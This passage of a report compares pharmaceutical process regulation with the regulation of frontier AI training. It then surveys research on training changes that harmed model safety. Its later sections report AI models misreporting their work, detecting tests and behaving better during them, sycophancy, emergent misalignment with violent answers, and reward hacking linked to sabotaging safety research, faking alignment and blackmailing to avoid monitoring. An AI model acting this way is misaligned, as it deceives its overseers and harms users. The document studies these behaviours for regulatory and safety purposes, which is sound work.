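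Moisture is on the list because the company can't rule out that damp powder flows badly. Changing the moisture limit requires only a moderate notification, because a powered feeder in the tablet press would reduce the harm. Speed and time are fixed at single values because the company also lacks data on them, but a later test for even mixing would catch most problems.

In the second version, the company has run designed experiments. Particles from 5 to 200 µm still mix well enough and don't affect how the tablet dissolves, so the permitted range is much wider. Moisture does not affect flow or the evenness of the dose within the range studied, so the company removes it from the list. Speed and time still matter, but the company now knows which combinations work and can use any of them. It has also learned enough about how the powder separates after mixing to drop the routine test for evenness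 at this step.

In the third version, the company adds an analyser that shines near-infrared light on the powder and measures how evenly it has mixed. The readings guide the blender, which may run longer for one batch than for another. Speed and time are still critical process parameters because they affect the mixture, but they are no longer established conditions, since the company controls the result directly and can adjust the settings.

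The analyser becomes an established condition, and the company needs prior approval to change how it works. This is stricter than the rule for the laboratory test in the first version. The annex doesn't explain the difference for blending, but it is probably because the company now relies on the analyser instead of fixed settings. If the analyser gave false readings, the blender might stop too early on every batch.

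### Why ignorance makes the list longer

In the blending example, the less a company knows about its process, the more details it has to bind itself to. A company can take an item off the list by showing that it doesn't matter, or that another control makes a limit on it unnecessary. Ramanadham similarly writes in *ICH Q12*, a set of slides for industry, that weaker development work is likely to mean more established conditions, and that stronger work gives companies a chance to have fewer.

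The rule puts the burden of proof on the party best able to do the research. It also gives companies a reason to do it, since they can later change any item they remove from the list without asking the regulator. If companies could instead leave out anything not known to be harmful, those that did the least research would have the shortest lists.

But more knowledge doesn't always shorten the list. In another of EMA's examples, a company grows cells that produce an antibody. Studies show that temperature has only a low to moderate effect on one of the antibody's critical attributes, so the permitted range widens from 37–38°C to 36–39°C and changes to temperature move to a lower reporting category. The same studies show that another setting, "Input Y", has a large effect, so the company still needs prior approval to change it. Limits on microbes also stay on the list at all three levels of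 knowledge, because contamination at that stage would be severe.

*A Vision for ICH Q12* (Lo Surdo, Cauchon and colleagues, 2021) describes how GSK applied the rule to a real product when it changed the size of a column used to purify an antibody. The company rated each item by how severely it could affect quality. Items with high ratings became established conditions, and items with low ratings did not. For items in the middle, GSK looked at data on the process and kept an item as an established condition if the data were missing. The number of binding items fell from 21 to 7.

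Because GSK rates severity alone, a frequent but trivial failure can't outrank a rare and dangerous one. But an item with a low rating could leave the list without new experiments, so the rating is very important. Evidence in this system includes prior knowledge and expert judgement, and reviewers have to decide how much of each is enough. In 2021, the trade association for generic drug makers complained that FDA hadn't made this clear, according to RAPS. It asked, for example, whether knowledge gathered in other countries would count.

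The rule also can't help with a variable that nobody has thought of, because a team can only rate the items in its diagram. Companies partly make up for this by disclosing what they never varied and testing the finished product. They also review their lists as they gain experience, and can add back an item that once seemed harmless.

### Who sees the manufacturing details?

The regulator receives the process description, the established conditions and the supporting evidence in confidence. Inspectors can also visit the factory and check the records of changes that the company didn't have to report. FDA grants this freedom only to sites with an effective quality system, meaning they can manage changes and catch problems without close supervision. It judges this from past inspections, complaints, defect reports and enforcement actions.

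Even the company selling the medicine may not have every detail. A supplier can file information about its ingredient directly with the FDA, and the drug company refers to that file in its application. The supplier must tell the drug company about relevant changes so the company can work out whether they affect the medicine.

The public sees much less. A US regulation, 21 CFR 314.430(g), generally prevents FDA from releasing the manufacturing methods in an application, including quality control procedures. Patients and doctors get the label, which gives the medicine's uses, doses and known risks. Anyone can also read FDA staff's reviews of approved drugs, with confidential material removed.

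This secrecy applies whether or not a detail is critical. The fact that the wrong blending speed could ruin a batch doesn't give the public any more right to know the speed. Drug regulation uses criticality to decide which details bind a company and which changes the company must report. It handles access separately, giving the regulator nearly everything and everyone else very little about production.

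### Has Q12 reduced paperwork?

Q12 was meant to save work for companies and regulators, but early experience suggested that it might create more. Pink Sheet's *Why ‘Established Conditions’ CMC Approach Could Generate More Supporting Information, Not Less* (2019; "CMC" stands for chemistry, manufacturing and controls), a trade press article, reported that in FDA's first discussions with applicants, reviewers focused much of their attention on the items that companies wanted to leave off the list. Hasmukh Patel, an FDA division director, said that these "invariably need more information" because the company would manage them on its own.

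The same thing had happened about a decade earlier, when companies began using quality by design. Reviewers looked hardest at the settings that companies called non-critical, in case one was dangerous. Companies responded with large amounts of evidence, and some ended up with complicated legal commitments on matters of doubtful importance. FDA had introduced established conditions largely to clear up this confusion.

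Pink Sheet's article appeared before ICH had finished Q12 and reports first impressions, not a measured increase in paperwork. But the problem follows from the rule itself, because a company needs evidence to prove that a detail doesn't matter, and somebody has to read that evidence. A company that lists every detail as binding has much less to prove at the start, though it will have more changes to report later.

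Some companies have avoided a lot of later reporting. According to Lo Surdo and colleagues, Pfizer got FDA's agreement to stop reporting changes to 42 non-critical process parameters and 65 details of its laboratory methods for one product. Changes to eight critical process parameters went from requiring prior approval to requiring moderate notification. Citeline's *How Firms Are Using ICH Q12 Guideline To Reduce US FDA Oversight* reports that Sandoz achieved a smaller reduction, cutting the established conditions in one application for a biological drug by 19%. These firms chose to take part, so their results may not be typical, and the figures measure relief from reporting, not whether the medicines improved.

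Relatively few companies have proposed established conditions. FDA accepted 10 requests for a pilot it announced in 2019, according to RAPS. By September 2023, it had received 25 applications with proposed established conditions, including those from the pilot, and approved 14. Ramanadham notes that FDA had not refused any application because of Q12, but some companies withdrew their proposals when reviewers asked for clarification.

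*Advancing Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS) Assessment to Support ICH Q12 Implementation* (Ward, 2026) gives a more recent count of about 45 applications asking for more flexible reporting. Of these, 28 were for biological drugs, 17 for other new drugs and none for generics. FDA found effective quality systems at 95% of the sites involved. Ward calls such requests "low-risk, high-reward" for companies with strong systems, although the companies most confident of passing were probably the most likely to apply.

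The flexibility can save time. In Ward's examples, a company that wants to make larger batches or replace a filling line can go ahead 30 days after notifying FDA instead of waiting for approval. Yet a survey described by ISPE, an engineering society for the drug industry, found that companies were slow to adopt established conditions but made good use of protocols for planned changes. A company using a protocol needs evidence about only one change it already wants to make, rather than about the many changes it may never make under a shorter list of established conditions.

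Many companies also had to rework their risk assessments because dividing parameters into critical and non-critical was too crude to support several reporting categories. Janssen added a middle category of "key" parameters, which may affect quality but are less likely to affect safety or effectiveness. Other companies used a continuous scale, and FDA found that the proposals were often more complicated than the examples in Q12. Older medicines were also difficult because their makers had developed them before Q8 and had never formally assessed which parameters were critical.

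Companies that sell worldwide have saved less because laws differ between countries. In 2021, EMA could accept protocols for planned changes, but EU law didn't yet allow companies to set their own established conditions in the way Q12 describes. A company could therefore persuade FDA that changes to a setting no longer needed reporting and still have to report them in Europe.

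## How does training a model differ from making a drug?

The drug method works best when a company makes the same product many times, can measure the properties that matter, can experiment on the process and knows how people will use the result. Training a frontier model doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. Drugs don't fully meet some of them either, as regulators have learned from several serious failures. Medicines from living cells are a better comparison than tablets, because their makers, like model developers, can't describe their products completely.

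### One run instead of many batches

A tablet factory repeats the same process for years. Batches differ slightly because the powder is damper or a machine has worn, and the company sets limits on its process parameters to keep these differences small. Companies have traditionally made three full-size batches in a row before launch to show that a process works reliably.

A frontier developer pre-trains a model once and then copies the finished weights. Since every copy is identical, the developer doesn't have to worry about quality varying between batches, which is one of the main reasons for controlling how a drug is manufactured. The developer can confirm that it is running the right model by checking a digital fingerprint of the file, which doesn't require disclosing the learning rate.

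But one run shows little about how reliable the process is. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in a partly random order, so a second run with the same settings would produce a somewhat different model. If a drug company finds a fault in one batch out of 50, it can look for what was unusual about that batch. A developer with one model can't tell from the run alone whether an odd behaviour came from the data, the rewards or chance. The drug company can also throw away a faulty batch cheaply, while a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will be tempted to patch it instead.

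Post-training is more like batch production, because developers can start from the same base model many times and change one thing each time. The Olmo 3 team, for example, ran fine-tuning four times at different learning rates. Developers can therefore gather much better evidence about the later stages of training than about pre-training.

### Measuring purity and measuring honesty

Two laboratories using the same method to measure a tablet's purity should get nearly the same number. Nobody has an equivalent measure of a model's honesty. Some tests count false answers to factual questions, while others count how often a model claims to have finished work that it hasn't done. A model can do well on factual questions and still give misleading accounts of its work, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it left known obstacles out of its reports.

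It is also hard to decide how much dishonesty is acceptable in a model. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describe drug regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments and giving the state the power to veto a product because of the results. Those experiments help companies set limits on critical quality attributes, because the companies know what was in the batches that patients took. If a model misreports its work in 2% of test tasks, AI developers have no comparable trial results to show how much harm this would cause in use, or whether 1% would be acceptable.

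Some safety properties are easier to measure than honesty. A developer can count how many of a fixed set of requests for help with weapons a model refuses, or how many questions about dangerous pathogens it answers correctly. These counts would work reasonably well as critical quality attributes if all developers used the same questions and grading rules. For honesty, a developer would have to choose a narrower measure, such as how often the model reports that its code passed a check when the code had failed.

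### Small experiments and unknown variables

Developers try out data mixes and settings on small models first because designed experiments need too many runs to do at full size. Testing every combination of five settings at two levels each takes 2⁵ = 32 runs. If a full run takes 10²⁶ operations and a small one takes 10²², all 32 small runs together take 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 0.3% of the full run.

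Drug companies also start with small equipment and scale up. A bigger blender may mix powder differently, but the drug molecule stays the same, whereas a bigger model can do things that a smaller one can't. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions work well for a model's average error in predicting text but are much less reliable for behaviour. For example, if a small model can't complete a long programming task, developers can't use it to find out whether a larger one would misreport the result.

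Drug experiments miss things as well. Abbott began selling capsules of ritonavir, an HIV drug, in 1996 and made about 240 batches without trouble. In 1998, new batches began failing a routine test of how well the drug dissolved. The molecule had started to form a previously unknown kind of crystal that was more stable and much less soluble. Traces of the new crystals made the rest of the drug crystallise in the same way, so Abbott could no longer reliably make the old form. It had to withdraw the capsules and move patients to a liquid version until it developed a new formulation.

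Regulators hadn't required Abbott to control the crystal form because the capsules contained ritonavir dissolved in a liquid. A team ranking the known variables could hardly have put an unknown crystal at the top. Abbott found the problem by testing the finished product. Drug regulation therefore depends on tests that catch what companies fail to predict. It doesn't require companies to understand everything in advance, and it would be unreasonable to demand this of AI developers.

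### Stated uses and general use

A medicine comes with stated uses and doses, so the company knows what harms to look for. Doctors sometimes prescribe it for other conditions, but even then it has far fewer uses than a general-purpose model, which may write a poem for one user and edit payroll software for another.

Customers also change how a model behaves by giving it instructions and tools. A chat model that might give bad advice about deleting files could delete them itself if a customer gave it control of a computer. The developer may later update the model's weights, standing instructions or filters. Drapeau (2026) warns in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that customers who use a supplier's model over the internet may not be able to detect these changes. He suggests tying evidence to a particular person, system, version and task, and reassessing it when any of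 them changes. For example, evidence that a model can find and summarise old incident reports wouldn't show that it can work out what caused a new incident.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that built an AI tool to rate manufacturing faults by risk. Staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it noticed that none of the faults at one site had been rated high-risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the site with no high ratings did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated faults as low or medium, including some that should have been high.

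The critical training detail was the site the data came from. Relying on data from one site caused no harm until the company used the tool at another, so a list of critical details for the original site could reasonably have left out the data's source. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. The developer of a general-purpose model can't formally assess every new use, but it can write a target profile for one hazard at a time, such as "gives no useful help with making a pathogen, whatever the instructions and tools".

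### Why biological medicines are a closer comparison

Chemists can usually describe the active ingredient of a tablet completely. Many biological medicines, such as antibodies, come from living cells and contain a mixture of slightly different versions of a large molecule. *Clinical and regulatory perspectives on biosimilar therapies and intended copies of biologics*, a review of such medicines in rheumatology, explains that subtle changes in production can significantly affect a medicine's safety, its effectiveness and the immune system's reaction to it. People in the industry used to say that "the process is the product", because they could fully describe the product only by how they made it. *EU pharmacovigilance regulatory requirements of anticancer biosimilar monoclonal antibodies* includes a similar saying, "the process makes the product".

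Frontier models are similar in this respect. A developer sets up the training process that produces the weights, rather than writing them by hand, and then has to find out what the model does.

Manufacturers of biological medicines still change their processes often, for example to make larger amounts or move production to another site. New clinical trials for every change would be impractical, so in 1996 FDA introduced the idea of "comparability". ICH (2006) sets out the international version in guideline Q5E. The company works out which properties a change might affect, then measures them in medicine made before and after it. It compares the molecules' structure and purity, and tests their biological activity, often on cells. If the results don't show whether a difference matters, the company may need studies in animals or patients.

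Q5E requires the two versions to be "highly similar" rather than identical, as *Macro- and Micro-Heterogeneity of Natural and Recombinant IgG Antibodies* notes, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any differences won't make the medicine less safe or effective. The approach remains current. On 13 October 2026, FDA finalised guidance on manufacturing changes to biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, and aligned it further with Q5E, according to Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026).

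Biosimilars are also an argument for keeping production details secret from competitors. A biosimilar's maker usually can't see the original company's process, so it studies the finished medicine and works backwards. *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development* argues that close agreement in laboratory and functional tests is the main evidence that such a copy will work like the original. A company can therefore make a safe medicine without knowing its rival's process, although regulators still see each company's process.

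Comparability would suit small updates to AI models. A developer that retrains a model to fix a problem could report what it changed, which safety properties the change might affect, and how both versions did on the same tests. The approach is less useful for a new generation of models, because Q5E is for medicines that are supposed to stay the same, while new models are meant to be more capable. The old model's results may be little help in assessing dangerous behaviour that only the new one is capable of.

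Even for medicines, a comparison can miss a rare harm. Eprex is a brand of erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. In 1998, its maker, part of Johnson & Johnson, replaced the drug's stabiliser, human albumin, with polysorbate 80. European regulators had worried that products from human blood might spread disease. Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed pure red cell aplasia. Their immune systems attacked both the drug and their own erythropoietin, and they almost stopped making red blood cells.

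*Quality changes to approved biotherapeutic product* attributes an increase in this disease to a change in erythropoietin's formulation, but researchers have disagreed about the mechanism. One leading explanation is that polysorbate 80, the new ingredient, drew substances out of the rubber stoppers in some syringes, and these substances provoked the immune reaction. If so, testing the ingredient and the stoppers separately would not have revealed the danger.

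A trial would probably have missed it too. If 1 patient in 10,000 has a reaction, a trial with 300 patients has about a 97% chance of including no cases. Doctors' reports revealed the problem after the change. AI developers need similar reports to find rare behaviours, and a record of training changes to look for their causes.

### Products that pass tests they should fail

Standard tests failed to detect a contaminant in heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients began to have severe allergic-type reactions to the drug. FDA received reports of 81 deaths with such symptoms, though it couldn't establish that heparin had caused them all. Somebody in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added a cheap substance, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Like heparin, it slows clotting, the main property the standard tests measured, so the contaminated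 heparin passed. Investigators identified the contaminant with more advanced methods that revealed its molecular structure.

An accurate description of the approved process wouldn't have exposed the contamination, because the contaminant wasn't part of that process. The FDA had also approved the Chinese plant as a supplier without inspecting it, because it confused the plant with another that had a similar name. The authorities needed better tests and visits to suppliers as well as documents.

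An AI model can pass a flawed test without anyone cheating, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the developer wanted it. Models can also detect some tests and behave differently during them, which a drug cannot do.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

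Other studies from 2025 examined how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an automated auditor, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests, misbehaviour increased in some tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions such as lying or sabotage. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But it also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

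The problem was affecting outside evaluations by 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments.

This weakens the case for replacing details of the process with tests of the product. In EMA's blending example, a company could stop registering the blender's speed because an analyser measured the mixture directly. Measuring the powder doesn't change how evenly it mixes, but a model may behave more honestly during an honesty test, so a good result alone doesn't make the training details irrelevant.

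Tests are still useful, particularly for showing that a danger exists. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves badly elsewhere. But when a developer relies on good test results, a regulator should ask whether the developer trained the model on similar tasks, and whether the developer's graders discouraged the model from mentioning tests. The answers would help the regulator decide how much to trust the results, though they wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

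### AI in drug factories

European drug regulators have proposed rules for AI models in the factories they inspect. Their draft, Annex 22, would add to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. PIC/S, an international group of inspection authorities, worked on the draft with the European Medicines Agency and also published it. PIC/S's *Annex 22* defines a use as critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and would accept only static, deterministic models for these uses. A static model doesn't learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI, including large language models, for critical work, but could use it for other work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking the outputs.

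Companies would have to meet strict testing conditions even for the permitted models. They would have to describe the expected inputs, including rare ones, and set the pass marks before testing. A model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. As a rule, nobody who had ever had access to a model's test data could train it, and the company would have to record when and how often it used those data. After any change, it would have to retest the model or justify not doing so.

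The draft would also require a drug company to obtain and review documentation on a model's selection, training, validation and testing, even if a supplier had done the work. This could give the company much more information than a business building on a frontier model gets under the EU's AI Act.

Drapeau points out that language models would have trouble meeting several of these conditions even without the ban. Customers who can't see the training data can't rule out contamination, and they may be unable to stop the supplier from changing the model. A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer, and the model can assign a high probability to a false statement. More disclosure would help customers check for contamination and track changes, but it wouldn't make the model's explanations or confidence scores reliable.

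IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a drug industry position paper, calls the draft restrictive. It notes that manufacturing rules typically assume "locked" algorithms and suggests that companies could use protocols for planned changes to manage models that keep learning.

Regulators may relax the draft. Their consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told Cell & Gene (2026) that the feedback favoured judging AI by its use as well as by the type of technology. EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about possible safeguards for generative AI (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). The agency asked experts how safeguards could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human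 oversight to be enough.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of sending a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year.

Annex 22 covers tools for making medicines, so it doesn't settle how to regulate models that the public uses. Still, drug regulators know the method of critical details especially well, and they first proposed keeping language models out of critical work, however much the models' developers disclosed.

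### Which parts of the drug method survive?

| Part of the method | How well it carries over to frontier models |
|---|---|
| Target profile | Well for one hazard or a defined use; poorly for everything a model might do |
| Critical quality attributes | Well for narrow behaviours that testers can count; poorly for broad ones such as honesty |
| Ranking variables by risk | Fairly well, but with more guesswork |
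| Designed experiments | Fairly well for post-training; mostly limited to small models for pre-training |
| Design space | Poorly, because safe ranges for one model may not apply to the next |
| Product tests in place of process limits | Poorly if the model may behave differently in tests |
| Comparison before and after a change | Well for small updates; less well for new generations |
| Reporting changes according to risk | Well, since developers can record what they changed |
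| A longer list when knowledge is poor | Well in principle, but the list would start very long |

The rule that a detail must be listed unless its effect on safety can be ruled out is especially useful because nobody has to know in advance which details are critical. If a regulator applied this rule strictly to AI, the list would initially include nearly all training details, because developers can rule out an effect on safety for only a few. Drug companies can tolerate long lists partly because regulators keep the details confidential. A long list of training details would be much harder to justify if developers had to publish it.

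The design space is the hardest part to adapt. A drug company can use its approved ranges for years because it keeps making the same medicine. A frontier developer may change its data, rewards and model design within months, so it could be training its next model before it has mapped the safe ranges for the last one. A more practical approach would be to record what changed since the last model and give evidence for each change the developer considers harmless.

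## Which training details have changed a model's safety?

A developer needs to know which training changes have turned out to be harmful before it can call a new one harmless. The evidence so far comes from one well-documented failure in a commercial product and from experiments in which researchers changed a model's training and then tested the model on something apparently unrelated. Several of the training details that affected safety would have looked unimportant beforehand.

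### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. On 27 April, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

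The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. OpenAI gives the most detail about a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company already used several signals in reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects what the model learns. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

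OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the launch:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety evaluations | No failure reported; they focused mostly on malicious users, with some tests on topics such as suicide and health |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
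| Test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The update had good scores, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite a few testers' misgivings, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its fuller account, published on 2 May, calls the explanation an "early assessment". The account doesn't give the weight of the new signal or the size of the increase in sycophancy, and it doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the user ratings. The incident is therefore good evidence that a change in rewards can harm a widely used model without causing it to fail the usual tests. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the cause, and outsiders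 can't repeat the training to find out.

OpenAI also admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes. It promised to add sycophancy tests, let behavioural problems block a launch, and announce even subtle updates.

### Narrow fine-tuning that spreads

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team named emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

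OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 questions in each. Bad advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, but good advice on the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money after training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder for developers to filter out.

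Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They fine-tuned the same models on secure code for comparison, since any fine-tuning can undo some of a model's earlier safety training. In one of their 240 prompts, they asked the model to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

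GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run out of two. A developer that tested a single run of a small model could easily have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless.

Training on bad advice seems to cause broader misalignment more easily than training on bad code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found that a model with only 3 billion weights gave misaligned answers 39% of the time after training on harmful medical advice, 42% after reckless sports advice and 51% after risky financial advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 35% across its models and subjects, and almost no misaligned answers after training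 on good data. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the teams used different models and tests, but they show that the risk isn't limited to huge models.

A model's safety can depend on its fine-tuning settings as well as its data. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that they usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the original value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding performance.

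Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar pattern, mainly in models with 32 billion weights. In most cases, the more closely a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became. Changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training made little difference once they accounted for how closely the model fitted the data. They also built two datasets from real answers on a chemistry forum, one from the most downvoted answers and one from the most upvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. A developer's statement that it used only highly rated human answers therefore doesn't rule out misalignment.

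Other researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. In one experiment, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found very large differences in susceptibility. The two newest models were the least susceptible, though newer models weren't consistently safer across the group. All eight gave less coherent answers after the fine-tuning, so some of what looks like malice in such tests may be damage to the model's abilities.

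The same doubts apply to repairs. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured by their tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. A developer that fixes such a fault would need to record both the fault and the fix, because later tests may show only that the model behaves well in the contexts tested.

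### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, after filtering out anything harmful. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that filtering may not be enough. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that misalignment could pass between models in the same way.

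The teacher's trait transferred strongly to the student when both models had the same starting weights, but Cloud's team didn't find this effect when the starting weights differed. They argue mathematically that a shared start helps because training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs, even numbers, then also tends to move the student's weights in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly attributes the weaker transfer between different models to parts of the signal that are specific to one model.

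Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models, most with 160 million weights, whose developers had released versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group trained on neutral numbers.

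| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but it makes transfer much stronger. Nobody reading the data would have noticed the signal. In models with 160 million weights, artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In models with a billion weights, they passed on 5% to 36%.

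Tang and colleagues also found that testing the teacher doesn't fully reveal what it will pass on. In a related experiment, the teacher learned its preference from documents. When the statements about the animal came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. To judge a student, a developer may therefore need to know how its teacher was trained.

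Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. They found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate add-on sizes and disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One model named a wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time when given the same standing instructions as in training, but 13% of the time with no instructions. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference when they trained all of the weights, though only in a very small model.

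Cloud's team had found the strongest and most consistent effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which it fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine those cases because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service fine-tunes a model, including whether it uses add-ons and of what size. Those details matter for safety because they affect whether unwanted traits can spread.

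### Rewards for cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program quit before the tests on it can run. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks during reinforcement learning also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developer's goals. The most reliable remedy they tried was to tell the model, in its instructions during training, that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it no longer became broadly misaligned.

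This remedy, called inoculation prompting, is counterintuitive. The usual explanation for why it works is that a model learns that it is a rule-breaker when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) independently repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong answers, then told the model about ways to cheat. By the end of training, it cheated nearly every time. It also became more willing to blackmail someone to avoid monitoring, or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. When they fixed the flaws in the tasks, training caused no such change. When they left the flaws in but added that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still cheated, but it scored about as well on the misalignment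 tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model by training it, before the reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 artificial documents that portrayed reward hacking as useful to developers. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, while the other models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A developer that asked the model about its views before the reinforcement learning would have thought the training had worked.

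The results from other teams are mixed. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from changing the instructions. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made an OpenAI model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but the model scored zero on their main measure of broad misalignment. They got a broader effect when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law or cars. The model became misaligned in many of these experiments, and the effect was much stronger in a version without safety training.

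Graders can also do harm by seeing a model's chain of thought, which is why Anthropic's accidental exposures mattered.

### What goes into the pre-training data

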